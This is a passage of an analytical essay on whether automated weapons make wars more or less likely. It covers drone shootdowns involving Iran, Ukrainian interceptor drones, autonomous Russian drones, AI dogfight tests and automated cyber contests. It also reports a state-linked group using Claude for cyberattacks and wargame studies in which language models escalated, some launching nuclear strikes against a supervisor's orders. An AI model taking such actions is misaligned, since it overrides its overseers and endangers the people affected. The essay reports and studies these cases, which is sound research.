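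In Lin-Greenberg's survey, officers wanted a stronger response when a pilot was involved, even one who survived, but the two responses in 2026 look about equal. The comparison is imperfect because both sets of strikes were also responses to other Iranian actions, and governments that are already fighting have less to lose by striking again. The restraint of 2019 may therefore have depended on the two sides being at peace, or at least wanting to be.

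### More fights, even if each is smaller

The main objection to the hopeful view is that leaders will use force more often if their own people are safe. Lin-Greenberg accepts this, and in a talk summarized in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he described it as a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they are protected from the consequences. He expects confrontations to become more frequent but generally less intense. He also says he found in a separate wargame that rivals may shoot at drones more readily than at crewed aircraft.

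Iran's account of the 2019 shootdown fits this view. NPR's *Trump Says He Called Off Strike On Iran* reports that an Iranian general said his forces could have hit a crewed American P-8 patrol plane nearby but chose to destroy only the drone, as a warning. The Pentagon disputed his count of the people on the plane and denied that it had left international airspace. If the general was telling the truth, the drone gave Iran a target it could attack without killing anyone, but Iran might not have fired at all if the drone hadn't been there.

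Whether the trade reduces the risk of war depends on how many more drones are lost and how much less likely each loss is to cause escalation. Suppose each crewed aircraft lost has a 10% chance of setting off a wider war and each drone has a 2% chance. Losing five drones is then about as dangerous as losing one crewed aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Launches Strikes on Iran in Retaliation for Downed Apache Helicopter* reports that the United States had lost around 30 MQ-9 drones in the war with Iran by June 2026. It had lost about three crewed aircraft to Iran, counting the Apache. In a crisis with the same ten-to-one ratio, losing ten drones would carry a risk of about 18%, compared with 10% for losing one crewed aircraft. The percentages are invented, and the ratio comes from a war that had already started, but the example illustrates how drones could make each incident less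 dangerous and still make war more likely.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, set out a similar calculation for small wars that grow into wars between great powers. They multiply the rate of small wars by the chance that great powers join in on opposing sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that nobody defuses it. The restraint Lin-Greenberg describes would lower the later terms, while moral hazard would raise the earlier ones. Kempkey and her co-authors also expect autonomous systems and shorter decision times to make it harder for great powers to deny involvement and hold back their proxies. That would weaken one of Lin-Greenberg's reasons for optimism, that a government can quietly disown a lost drone.

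### Misread signals

Signalling with machines works only if the other side understands the signal. After Iran shot down the Global Hawk, the commander of its Revolutionary Guard said that the shootdown carried a "clear, decisive, firm and accurate message". Trump wondered in public whether it was a junior person's mistake. The misunderstanding probably helped to keep the peace, because it gave him a reason not to treat the shootdown as a deliberate challenge.

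The loss of the Apache may have been a misunderstanding that had the opposite effect. Trump said that Iran had shot the helicopter down. An American official said it had collided with an Iranian drone, and it was unclear whether the collision was intentional, according to the Associated Press' *US strikes Iran after Trump blames Tehran for downing Army helicopter* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the drone was reportedly a Shahed, which flies to preprogrammed coordinates, so an accident is plausible. The United States struck Iran anyway, and Iran said it had retaliated against the American naval base in Bahrain.

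A crewed aircraft can also collide with something or stray across a border, but its pilot can answer the radio or explain afterwards. When a drone crosses a border, the government on the other side has to guess whether someone sent it there. This happens regularly along NATO's eastern edge. In September 2026, allied jets shot down a drone over Lithuania, according to KSL's *NATO jets down drone over Lithuania*. Neither this nor the Romanian shootdowns led to a wider war. But both Russia and NATO have strong reasons to avoid one, so these cases are weak evidence that the absence of a crew prevented escalation.

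### After the machines have won

Armies fight for control of the air for what it lets them do afterwards. In July 2026 Iran attacked an American base in Jordan with drones and ballistic missiles for five days in a row. *How Iran Adapted Its Attacks as U.S. War Munitions Dwindled* (Schmitt and Cooper, 2026) reports that the defenders used up Patriot interceptors, and that on the fifth day a missile got through and killed three soldiers. More than 100 other troops were wounded in Jordan that week. The earlier waves were largely a contest between machines, but people were killed and wounded as a result.

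Small drones also let an army hunt individual people. Faine Greenwood, who keeps a database of such attacks, writes that the deliberate killing of civilians with cheap, short-range drones has become "exponentially more common since early 2024" (Greenwood 2026, *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?*). A side that has lost its interceptors has little protection against such attacks.

A supporter of the hopeful view could reply that a government whose machines have lost should expect to lose the war and make peace. That would be sensible if the fight between machines reliably predicted who would win the war, but a government that still has soldiers, missiles or money can hope to do better next time. By American estimates, the war damaged or destroyed as much as 85% of Iran's drones and the industry that makes them, yet Iran kept attacking, according to the Washington Institute's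 *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)*. The two countries were still exchanging strikes at the end of August.

### Evidence that could decide the question

The most useful comparison would be between losses in the same rivalry at about the same time. If using machines reduces retaliation, governments should respond less violently to losing a drone than to losing an aircraft whose crew survived, and this difference should persist after fighting has begun. The two American losses in 2026 suggest that it may not persist, but two cases are far too few to establish this.

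Researchers would also need to find the incidents that governments kept quiet about. If governments often keep drone losses quiet, the public record makes these losses look more dangerous than they are. On the other hand, looking only at how each shootdown ended would ignore that some happened because no crew was at risk. Deaths per year of a rivalry would therefore be a better measure than deaths per incident.

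Losing machines instead of soldiers could also change how long wars last, because deaths can provoke revenge but can also turn people against a war. If the main effect is less desire for revenge, ceasefires should come sooner and last longer when drones make up most of the losses. If the main effect is weaker opposition to the war, governments will keep fighting for as long as their factories can replace the drones.

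Ukraine may offer the best evidence on what happens to people after machines fight each other. Analysts could find stretches of the front where one side's interceptors had cleared the other's drones from the sky, then count the dead on both sides over the following weeks. A fall in total deaths would support the view that such fights can restrain war, but it would count against that view if the losing side's deaths rose by more than the winning side's fell.

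## How far machines already fight machines

People still direct both sides in most fights between machines. Over Ukraine, interceptor drones have destroyed thousands of Russian drones in a single month, but soldiers choose the targets and fly many of the interceptors by hand. In test flights, software has flown a real fighter jet against a human pilot. The clearest case of automated systems attacking each other without human control is a 2016 hacking contest in Las Vegas.

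Nearly all the figures from Ukraine come from its wartime officials, who have reasons to advertise success. Outsiders can rarely check these figures, and they don't always agree with each other.

### From radar to impact

When radars detect a drone approaching over Ukraine, a central system shows its track to the air-defence units in its path. In ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026), an Associated Press story, commander Volodymyr Serdiuk follows this display on a tablet, where a circle marks the airspace his unit protects and a red marker shows an approaching drone. Serdiuk's crew has heavy machine guns, but crews that fly interceptor drones can use the same kind of display, because the air force has built drone control into its wider air-defence system, according to Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three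 Russian drones*.

When a drone enters their sector, the crew launches an interceptor at it. One soldier flies the interceptor using its camera feed, and a second may guide him. The pilot has to spot the drone, often at night, and get behind it. He then flies the interceptor into the target himself, although on some models he can lock the software onto the target and the interceptor steers itself for the rest of the chase.

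The last part of the chase takes seconds. A propeller-driven Shahed cruises at a little under 200 km/h, and the fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reach 300 to 400. At 350 km/h, an interceptor gains about 45 metres a second on it. If the interceptor's camera picks up the Shahed half a kilometre ahead, the pilot has around eleven seconds to line up the hit.

Interceptors are also cheap. The Sting, a typical model, costs around $2,300 (Rushton, 2026, *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*). Outside estimates of the cost of an ordinary Shahed usually range from about $20,000 to $50,000. Even at the low end, Ukraine could use eight Stings on every Shahed and still spend less than Russia on the hardware. This comparison leaves out the radars, the crews, and the damage from any Shahed that gets through.

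Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands the Ukrainian air force's unmanned air defence, said in February that the country had no trouble producing interceptors but needed people to operate them. He invited gamers and IT specialists to apply.

### One drone in three

Cherevashenko also said that interceptors accounted for 30% of the aerial targets Ukraine destroyed, which is the best-known statistic about this fight.

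Researchers from a Ukrainian unit called Group 12 gave a similar figure, but as a share of all the drones detected in Ukrainian airspace rather than of those destroyed. They counted more than 1,500 kills by interceptors as of January and February, and put their share at 20 to 33%, according to dev.ua's *Ukrainian interceptor drones have already shot down about a third* (2026). If 5,000 drones came in and Ukraine shot down 83% of them, 30% of the drones destroyed would be about 1,250, and 30% of the drones detected would be 1,500. The gap is small enough that both figures could be roughly right, though the second would mean interceptors shot down somewhat more drones.

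Interceptors then became much more common. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), citing Ukrainian sources, reports that they flew nearly 55% more combat sorties in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russia launched nearly 7,500 long-range drones in May, according to a researcher Rushton interviewed. These figures can't be used to calculate an interception rate, because the 3,500 include other types of drone.

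Ukraine's overall interception rate against ordinary Shaheds also rose. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said in June that it had gone from 83% to 91%, according to *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* (Petrov, 2026). Rushton puts the peak at around 95%.

### The jets

Russia responded by putting jet engines on its Shahed-type drones, which are called Geran. The jet-powered Geran-4 flies at 500 to 600 km/h, so an interceptor that starts behind it at 350 km/h can't catch up. A propeller-driven Shahed takes about six minutes to cross a sector 20 kilometres wide, while a jet at 550 km/h takes a little over two. "They're moving so fast that we can't get a proper lock on them," Serdiuk told the Associated Press.

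Harasym and his colleagues counted around 350 jets launched by Russia in June and 1,500 in July. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was building about 3,000 a month.

Official interception rates since then look like this:

| Period (2026) | Who gave the figure | Jet-powered drones | Ordinary drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | President Zelenskyy | 55% | not given |
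| A week in late November | General Staff | 77% | 91% |
| 6 December | Commander-in-chief Drapatyi | at least 80% | 95 to 100% |

*Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) gives the September and December figures, and *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) gives the November ones. The General Staff counted ordinary drones as "neutralized", which can include jamming, but counted jet-powered ones only if Ukraine shot them down. Mykhailo Drapatyi's range for ordinary drones depends on the weather, and he may have been describing good weeks.

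The improvement against jets is large, but Russia offset most of it by launching more of them. In September, 45% of 2,730 jets went unintercepted, which is about 1,230 in the month or 290 a week. In the late November week, the interception rate was 22 percentage points higher, but 255 jets still got past the defenders. Some of those may have crashed or missed. These figures imply that Russia launched about 1,100 jets that week, well above the rate at which Ukrainian intelligence thought it was building them in August.

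Drapatyi said that F-16s shoot down 40% of the jet-powered drones, and that Ukraine is short of the missiles F-16s fire. So as the Russian drones got faster, pilots in cockpits took on a large part of shooting them down. People who cite Ukraine as a preview of war between machines tend to overlook that an F-16 shooting down a Geran is a fight between a person and a machine.

Ukraine's monthly totals cannot update the one-in-three figure because they don't give each weapon's share of interceptions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet-powered attack drones and 4,455 other drones, including unarmed decoys. It credits the interceptions jointly to aircraft, missile units, gun crews, drone operators and electronic warfare.

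More than twelve Sky Sentinel robotic gun turrets now also protect Kyiv and have shot down some jet drones, including Geran-5s, according to the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, UNITED24 (2026). The turrets hit jet drones on their final approach by filling the air ahead of them with shrapnel, a Ukrainian air force reserve officer explained in The New Voice of Ukraine's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026).

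The official tallies for turrets are a good reason for caution. In October the ministry credited turrets in a private air-defence project with more than 60 targets. Vivdych (2026) noticed in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv* that the ministry had given the same figure two weeks earlier for all private air-defence teams. Both statements could be true only if turrets made nearly all of the private teams' kills.

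### The trial in Kharkiv region

In June 2026 Fedorov announced that an interceptor had destroyed a Shahed over Kharkiv region with 95% of the process from launch to impact automated. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), the operator needs only "one click" to choose a target, and the interceptor flies toward it. As it gets close, its software recognizes the target and guides it in. The developer, a company in Ukraine's state-backed defence technology cluster, Brave1, took it from prototype to combat in less than a year.

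The ministry gives the same percentage and procedure for the semi-autonomous MaXon interceptor. Because nobody has to fly such a drone by hand, an army short of trained pilots would value it even if a person had to approve every attack.

Fedorov did not explain what the 95% measures. If it counts steps, one click in a twenty-step process is 5%. If it counts time, an operator who takes five seconds to choose a target for a six-minute flight does 1.4% of the work. Neither number measures how much depends on the click, since the same click could destroy a friendly aircraft.

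A human operator who approves an attack by selecting a marker on a map might know little about the target. A pilot who chases a Shahed drone by camera sees it before he hits it. The operator's marker represents a radar track, so he relies on the radar, on whoever identified the track and on the software's final check.

This was also one announced success against one kind of target, and Fedorov did not say how many attempts had failed. The sky over a war zone is a relatively easy place for such software, since there are few civilian aircraft to confuse it.

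### Hitting a jet head-on

Interceptors too slow to catch a jet from behind can still hit it head-on. On 8 December, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that an AI-guided interceptor had destroyed a Geran-5 this way, using a system from the American-Ukrainian company Perennial Autonomy (Laichter (2026), in *AI-guided drone takes down Geran-5 head-on, Ukraine says*).

An interceptor flying at 350 km/h toward a jet flying at 550 km/h closes the gap at 250 metres a second. If the jet first appears on the interceptor's camera at half a kilometre, they pass each other two seconds later. In that time the interceptor has to detect the jet, predict where their paths will cross and correct its course. A person watching through a video link could not do this, so the interception requires software.

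The announcements left out the date, the place, the unit and the model of interceptor. They described only the guidance, so it is unclear how the crew selected the Geran-5. Brave1 published the developer's footage, which Brave1 said showed the attack. It also said two developers in its network were working on head-on interception and seven manufacturers on guidance for the final approach to targets faster than 400 km/h.

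If a person did select the Geran-5, they made that decision while there was time for it, and the software did only the part that had to happen at machine speed. Whether that arrangement can last depends on how early people can detect the target. Radar gives a crew some warning of a drone flying toward Kyiv, but troops at the front may get none.

Self-guidance had already spread among drones that attack ground targets. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that it raised their success rate from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%, so that an army could destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The study was based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who had a commercial interest in the drones. It also found that Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024,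 equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds that its factories built that year.

### Russian drones that may choose their own targets

Evidence that drones already choose whom to attack comes mostly from the Russian side, by way of Ukrainians who examine the wreckage.

The most frequently cited example is the V2U, a drone that Russia reportedly deployed in February 2025. The Ukrainian outlet Frontliner reports in *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* that Ukrainian forces intercepted one near Pokrovsk that October, and describes it as able to select targets by itself and coordinate with dozens of other drones. Ukrainian military intelligence had earlier taken a V2U apart and reported finding a processor from the American company Nvidia on a Chinese-made computer. Such a processor can run image recognition, but so can many devices that aren't weapons,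 so whether the V2U can select its own targets depends more on its software than on the chip.

The drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov told the BBC that in autumn 2025 he examined a captured Russian drone that could find and attack targets on its own (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). It neither sent nor received signals, which is good evidence that nobody was steering it. But a drone flying to fixed coordinates could also operate without signals, so their absence doesn't show that this one could find its own targets.

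Frontliner also writes that the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, uses machine vision to detect and strike targets on its own. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports that some Gerans steer by comparing the ground below with stored images from Google's maps. This lets them navigate without satellite signals, which Ukraine jams. Navigating this way does not require a drone to choose its own targets, though the two abilities are easy to confuse.

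In the spring of 2026, many people close to the fighting doubted that drones were fully autonomous. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which drew on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts, concluded that no drone yet combined navigation, detection, target selection and attack without a human pilot. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, said that Russian operators still had to choose the target, but that their drones were increasingly able to pursue it once they had.

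One interviewee disagreed with that conclusion. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. This may be the best way to reconcile the accounts, since a few V2Us could be choosing their own targets while people choose the targets for nearly all other drones. An analyst looking at the whole war would hardly notice the exceptions.

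Poor reliability was one reason for holding back. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, although Ukraine had plenty of footage to train them on. Russia has repainted aircraft and put tyres on them, apparently so that they no longer match the images in a drone's memory. The founder of a German company said its model identified Russian vehicles with over 80% certainty, but that figure is the model's confidence, and its actual error rate could be much higher than 20%.

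Frontliner makes the strongest claim, that Russian swarms and Ukrainian interceptors already adjust to each other's behaviour during attacks, with people "reduced to observers". That would be very close to the automated exchange that writers on flash war fear. But Frontliner doesn't name an attack where this happened, and the claim is hard to reconcile with an air force that is recruiting gamers to fly its interceptors. McAuliffe (2026) is more believable. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, published in September, says that a battlefield full of such drones had not yet arrived but was plausible within a few years.

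### The strike on Kyiv of 2 December 2026

On 2 December, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs. They killed nine people, injured 47, and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026).

Beskrestnov, by then a presidential adviser, thought the drones had chosen their own targets, and he cited the scattered pattern of the hits. Ukraine had jammed both satellite navigation and radio control over the capital, so the drones could not fly to coordinates or take orders from an operator. He concluded that they had used their own guidance and attacked "anywhere".

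If he is right, Ukraine's jamming helped take the Russian operator out of the loop. Without it, someone in Russia might have steered each drone to a particular building, such as a power plant. With it, the drones still came down on a city of some three million people. Beskrestnov himself noted that jamming cannot bring a Shahed down or direct it to a specific area. (The Associated Press reported in October that Ukraine does use electronic warfare and AI to steer drones into narrow corridors, so Ukrainian specialists may not agree about this.)

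Scattered hits are weak evidence, however, because we would expect them whether the drones picked targets badly or had lost their way. Hits on one type of building, at a rate well above chance, would be more convincing.

The wreckage offers some support. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that the drones had an autonomous guidance system, and that Russia runs such systems on cheap hobbyist computers like the Raspberry Pi 4 or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. These 29 drones were autonomous weapons if their software attacked whatever building it recognized, but if someone had loaded pictures of a particular building before launch, they were looking for a target that a person had chosen.

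The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska quotes, believes Russia is using Kyiv as a test range. He counts roughly 60 to 65 jets launched at the city in daylight over 48 hours. Drones are more effective at night, so Russia must have had a reason to attack by day. Luzghin thinks Russian engineers want to adjust the cameras and software that guide the drones, and that residents' videos show them where each drone hit. This is plausible but hard to confirm without evidence from Russia. Luzghin also thinks the strikes are meant to frighten people, which would be enough to explain attacks in the middle of the day.

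### Robots on the ground

Ground robots are further behind. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of ground robots and small drones but no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns. People operated all the machines by remote control, though CSIS calls the attack the first fully unmanned operation.

The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes a machine gun that detects and tracks people automatically but leaves the firing to a person. Ukrainian and Russian soldiers may wear the same uniform, and the company worries that the software would shoot the wrong ones. A company representative told the BBC that "we can enable" automatic fire once ground forces have enough experience to judge when it is safe. Automation has gone further in the air, probably because it is much easier to tell a Shahed drone from a friendly aircraft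 than to tell the two armies' soldiers apart.

### Dogfights in a simulator

Aircraft software has had more freedom in tests than in the war. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s against each other at close range, using only guns. Heron Systems, a small American company, beat Lockheed Martin for first place. Its program was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it flew an enormous number of simulated fights and repeated whatever worked.

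The winner then fought an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset in a simulator, and won all five rounds. In the last round, the pilot changed his tactics and survived longer.

The conditions favoured the program. It received exact information about the other aircraft's position and movement, which a real pilot has to work out from sight and instruments. It also repeatedly flew straight at its opponent, firing as they closed. Air Force training rules forbid this because of the danger of a collision, but a collision in the simulator would have done no real damage. The result still had some value, since a general might want an uncrewed aircraft that takes such risks, but it was better evidence of the program's aim and risk-taking than of its ability to find an enemy in a real sky.

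### The X-62A

DARPA next tried the idea in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies in California. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI programs flew it on 21 test flights, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to attacks.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 in what DARPA called the first dogfight between an AI-controlled aircraft and a human pilot. The jets came within about 600 metres of each other at up to 1,900 km/h. They carried no live weapons. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights.

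DARPA did not say who won. Its stated aim was to find out whether a machine-learning program could fly a fighter safely and within the rules of air combat training, and the flights showed that it could. They did not show whether the program would beat a good pilot in a war, where both would have missiles and the starting positions would not be agreed in advance.

In 2016, Frank Kendall warned that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control. In May 2024, as Secretary of the Air Force, he rode in the AI-controlled X-62A and told the Associated Press afterward that he had seen enough to trust such an AI to decide whether to launch weapons. But these flights test how well the AI flies, and an AI that flies well could still attack the wrong aircraft.

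Later tests moved to longer ranges. In 2025 the German company Helsing put its AI agent, Centaur, in control of a Swedish Gripen E fighter with a safety pilot on board. Centaur manoeuvred for a missile shot against a distant opponent, which in one flight was a real Gripen. It signalled when to fire, but the pilot kept control of firing.

Two uncrewed jets have since destroyed other uncrewed jets with air-to-air missiles. Turkey's Kizilelma did it in late November 2025, and Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat did it over Australia about a week later. In the Australian test, a crew aboard a radar plane authorized the shot. Both targets were practice drones that could not fight back.

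### Computer networks

Automation has gone furthest in computer networks, because software can act there without a vehicle or a radio link. In the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge on 4 August 2016, seven teams entered systems that had to compete without help from their makers. The organizers gave all seven systems the same unfamiliar programs, which contained security flaws. Each system had to find the flaws, repair its own copies and attack its opponents' copies.

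A system lost points if its patched programs ran slowly or stopped working. It could also analyze its rivals' patches and attacks and adapt to them. The systems competed for more than 90 rounds with no human input. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.

This was a contest between automated forces that chose what to attack and responded to each other, but it was a very tame one. The programs ran on a simplified operating system with seven basic system calls, while an ordinary operating system has hundreds. The organizers could also stop the game at any time, which no one can do in a war. Mayhem then entered a contest against human hackers at the DEF CON conference and finished last.

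DARPA's successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. It used large language models and real open-source software, with 54 million lines of code in the final round. The seven finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The average task cost about $152, much less than a specialist would charge.

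The successor was more realistic but less like combat, because all the systems defended and none attacked another. Its results are good evidence that machines can repair software, but they don't show what happens when an automated defender faces an automated attacker that is trying to get around it.

Real attackers have automated much of their work. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses and stealing passwords. People still picked the targets, as with the interceptor in Kharkiv region, and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

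Models improved quickly after that. In April 2026 Anthropic compared how well two of them could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The older one, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and the newer one, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times. Britain's AI Security Institute then tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and the model completed all the steps in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show how the model would perform against a defended one.

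Defenders use the same models. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed most of them in its next release. Mozilla's engineers had to check the reports and approve the fixes, and then users had to install the update, but an attacker can skip all of these steps. If attackers keep getting faster, defenders will be tempted to let software install fixes and cut off suspicious connections without human approval.

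### Which kind of combat each case was

| Case | What the software did | What people did | Kind of combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interception over Ukraine | Sometimes steered the last stretch | Chose the target and flew the drone | Remote operation, sometimes with terminal guidance |
| Kharkiv trial | Flew out, recognized the Shahed and hit it | Selected the target with a click | Terminal guidance, extended to the whole flight |
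| Head-on interception | Aimed and corrected in the final seconds | Not disclosed | Terminal guidance |
| V2U and the December strike on Kyiv | Possibly searched for and chose targets | Launched the drones toward an area | Possible autonomous attack, by one side only |
| Lyptsi | Very little | Operated every machine | Remote operation |
| AlphaDogfight | Flew and fired in a simulator | Set the rules | Simulated contest between automated forces |
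| X-62A | Flew the aircraft | Flew the opposing jet and supervised | Person against machine |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | Attacked, repaired and adapted | Set the rules | Contest between automated forces |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Found and repaired flaws | Set the tasks | None, because nobody attacked |

No publicly documented battle has yet involved automated forces on both sides that chose targets and responded to each other. Russia may have fielded weapons that choose targets, but the Ukrainians who shoot at those weapons still mostly choose targets themselves.

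If Ukraine changed that and let its interceptors attack any Shahed they found, both sides of the fight over Kyiv could be autonomous. It still would not resemble a flash war, because a Shahed does not shoot back. In the earlier model, where each shot provokes *k* shots in reply, *k* would be close to zero, and a mistaken interception would end with one lost drone. The risk would be much greater if both sides automated weapons that return fire, such as armed patrol aircraft along a border, or software that responds to an intrusion by attacking the network it seems to come from.

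## Whether AI decision-makers escalate: evidence from wargames

Most of the evidence on whether AI escalates conflicts comes from wargames, because there are no real machine-versus-machine battles to study. Language models playing national leaders have often escalated in these games, sometimes to nuclear strikes, but how often they do so depends heavily on the rules and the wording of the prompt. The games are much weaker evidence about flash wars, because hardly any test what happens at machine speed.

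People who cite this research often merge the claim that an AI system will choose to escalate, for example by ordering a strike where a person would have waited, with the claim that fast systems will escalate through their interaction without either choosing to. These problems need different remedies. Retraining an aggressive model would not keep two cautious ones from misreading each other, and if both sides were slowed down, one of them could still order a nuclear strike after an hour of deliberation.

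### What a wargame can show

The organizers of a wargame put players in an invented conflict, give them rules and information, and record what they decide. Armies use some games to teach officers and others to answer questions. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games are especially useful for studying nuclear war because nuclear-armed states have never fought one against each other. Panda and Reddie care less about what players decide than about how they decide it, such as which intelligence they ignored or whether talking in a team made them more aggressive.

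Wargames are a poor way to estimate probabilities. If players use nuclear weapons in 95% of games, that does not mean the chance of nuclear war in a real crisis is 95%. Players know that nobody will die, and researchers can rarely run a game with people more than a few times. Games also push players to act when a real government might do nothing, according to *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* observes that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

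Language models can play hundreds of games in a few hours. But repetition only measures one model, including its biases, more precisely, much as asking one voter the same question a thousand times would not predict an election. Panda and Reddie therefore think that games between models are evidence about models and provide little evidence about how people would fight. That is a serious objection to using the games to forecast human wars, but a smaller one here, because this section is about how the models behave.

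### RAND's game with imagined machines

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American think tank RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* in 2020. In their wargame, people played China, the United States and American allies in a future East Asian crisis, with large autonomous forces on both sides. Players could change how much autonomy their forces had, and they used these settings to signal resolve.

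According to an account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, China declared in the wargame that it would impose its will on the region. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China's AI next directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. This bewildered the Americans, and the blockade failed.

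China next used submarines and drones to try to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. In response, the two countries sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China then fired missiles at the whole fleet. The fleet withdrew with casualties, and China declared victory. If the game had continued, the American side would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

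RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa account emphasizes misunderstanding more. The Chinese side may have thought that destroying uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk, but its opponents responded by killing a crew. This response is some evidence against the theory that governments react little to losing machines.

According to the same account, RAND thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, because people could intervene and losing machines would matter less than losing people. It was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. Japan and the United States mostly had the safer arrangement, and China the more dangerous one. Japan and the United States still did not win the game, because their arrangement left China to decide when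 to escalate.

This was a single game with imagined machines, and nobody played the same crisis with ordinary crewed forces for comparison. The game is a good source of ideas about how interaction might lead to escalation, but it can't show that autonomy caused the escalation.

### The first games between language models

Later research replaced the human players with software. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) invented eight nations, named after colours and loosely based on real countries. In each simulation, a single language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, played all eight. A simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. In each turn, a nation could take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade negotiations to nuclear attack, and another model then described the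 consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

All five models tested in the wargames escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even from a neutral start. They tended to build up arms against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

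Rivera and colleagues warned that their prompts probably affected the results. For instance, the prompts described some nations as wanting to change the world order. Because one model played all eight nations, an arms race could have come from the model's own tendencies or from its copies reacting to each other.

These games also had no human players, so they could not show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of 107 national security experts with those of players simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when details of the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options.

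Both studies tested models from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 2, which companies have since replaced. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 from 12 newer models. Despite their better reasoning, these models even launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In the most discussed experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had far more nuclear warheads and the other far more soldiers, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

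Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored each action, for example 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

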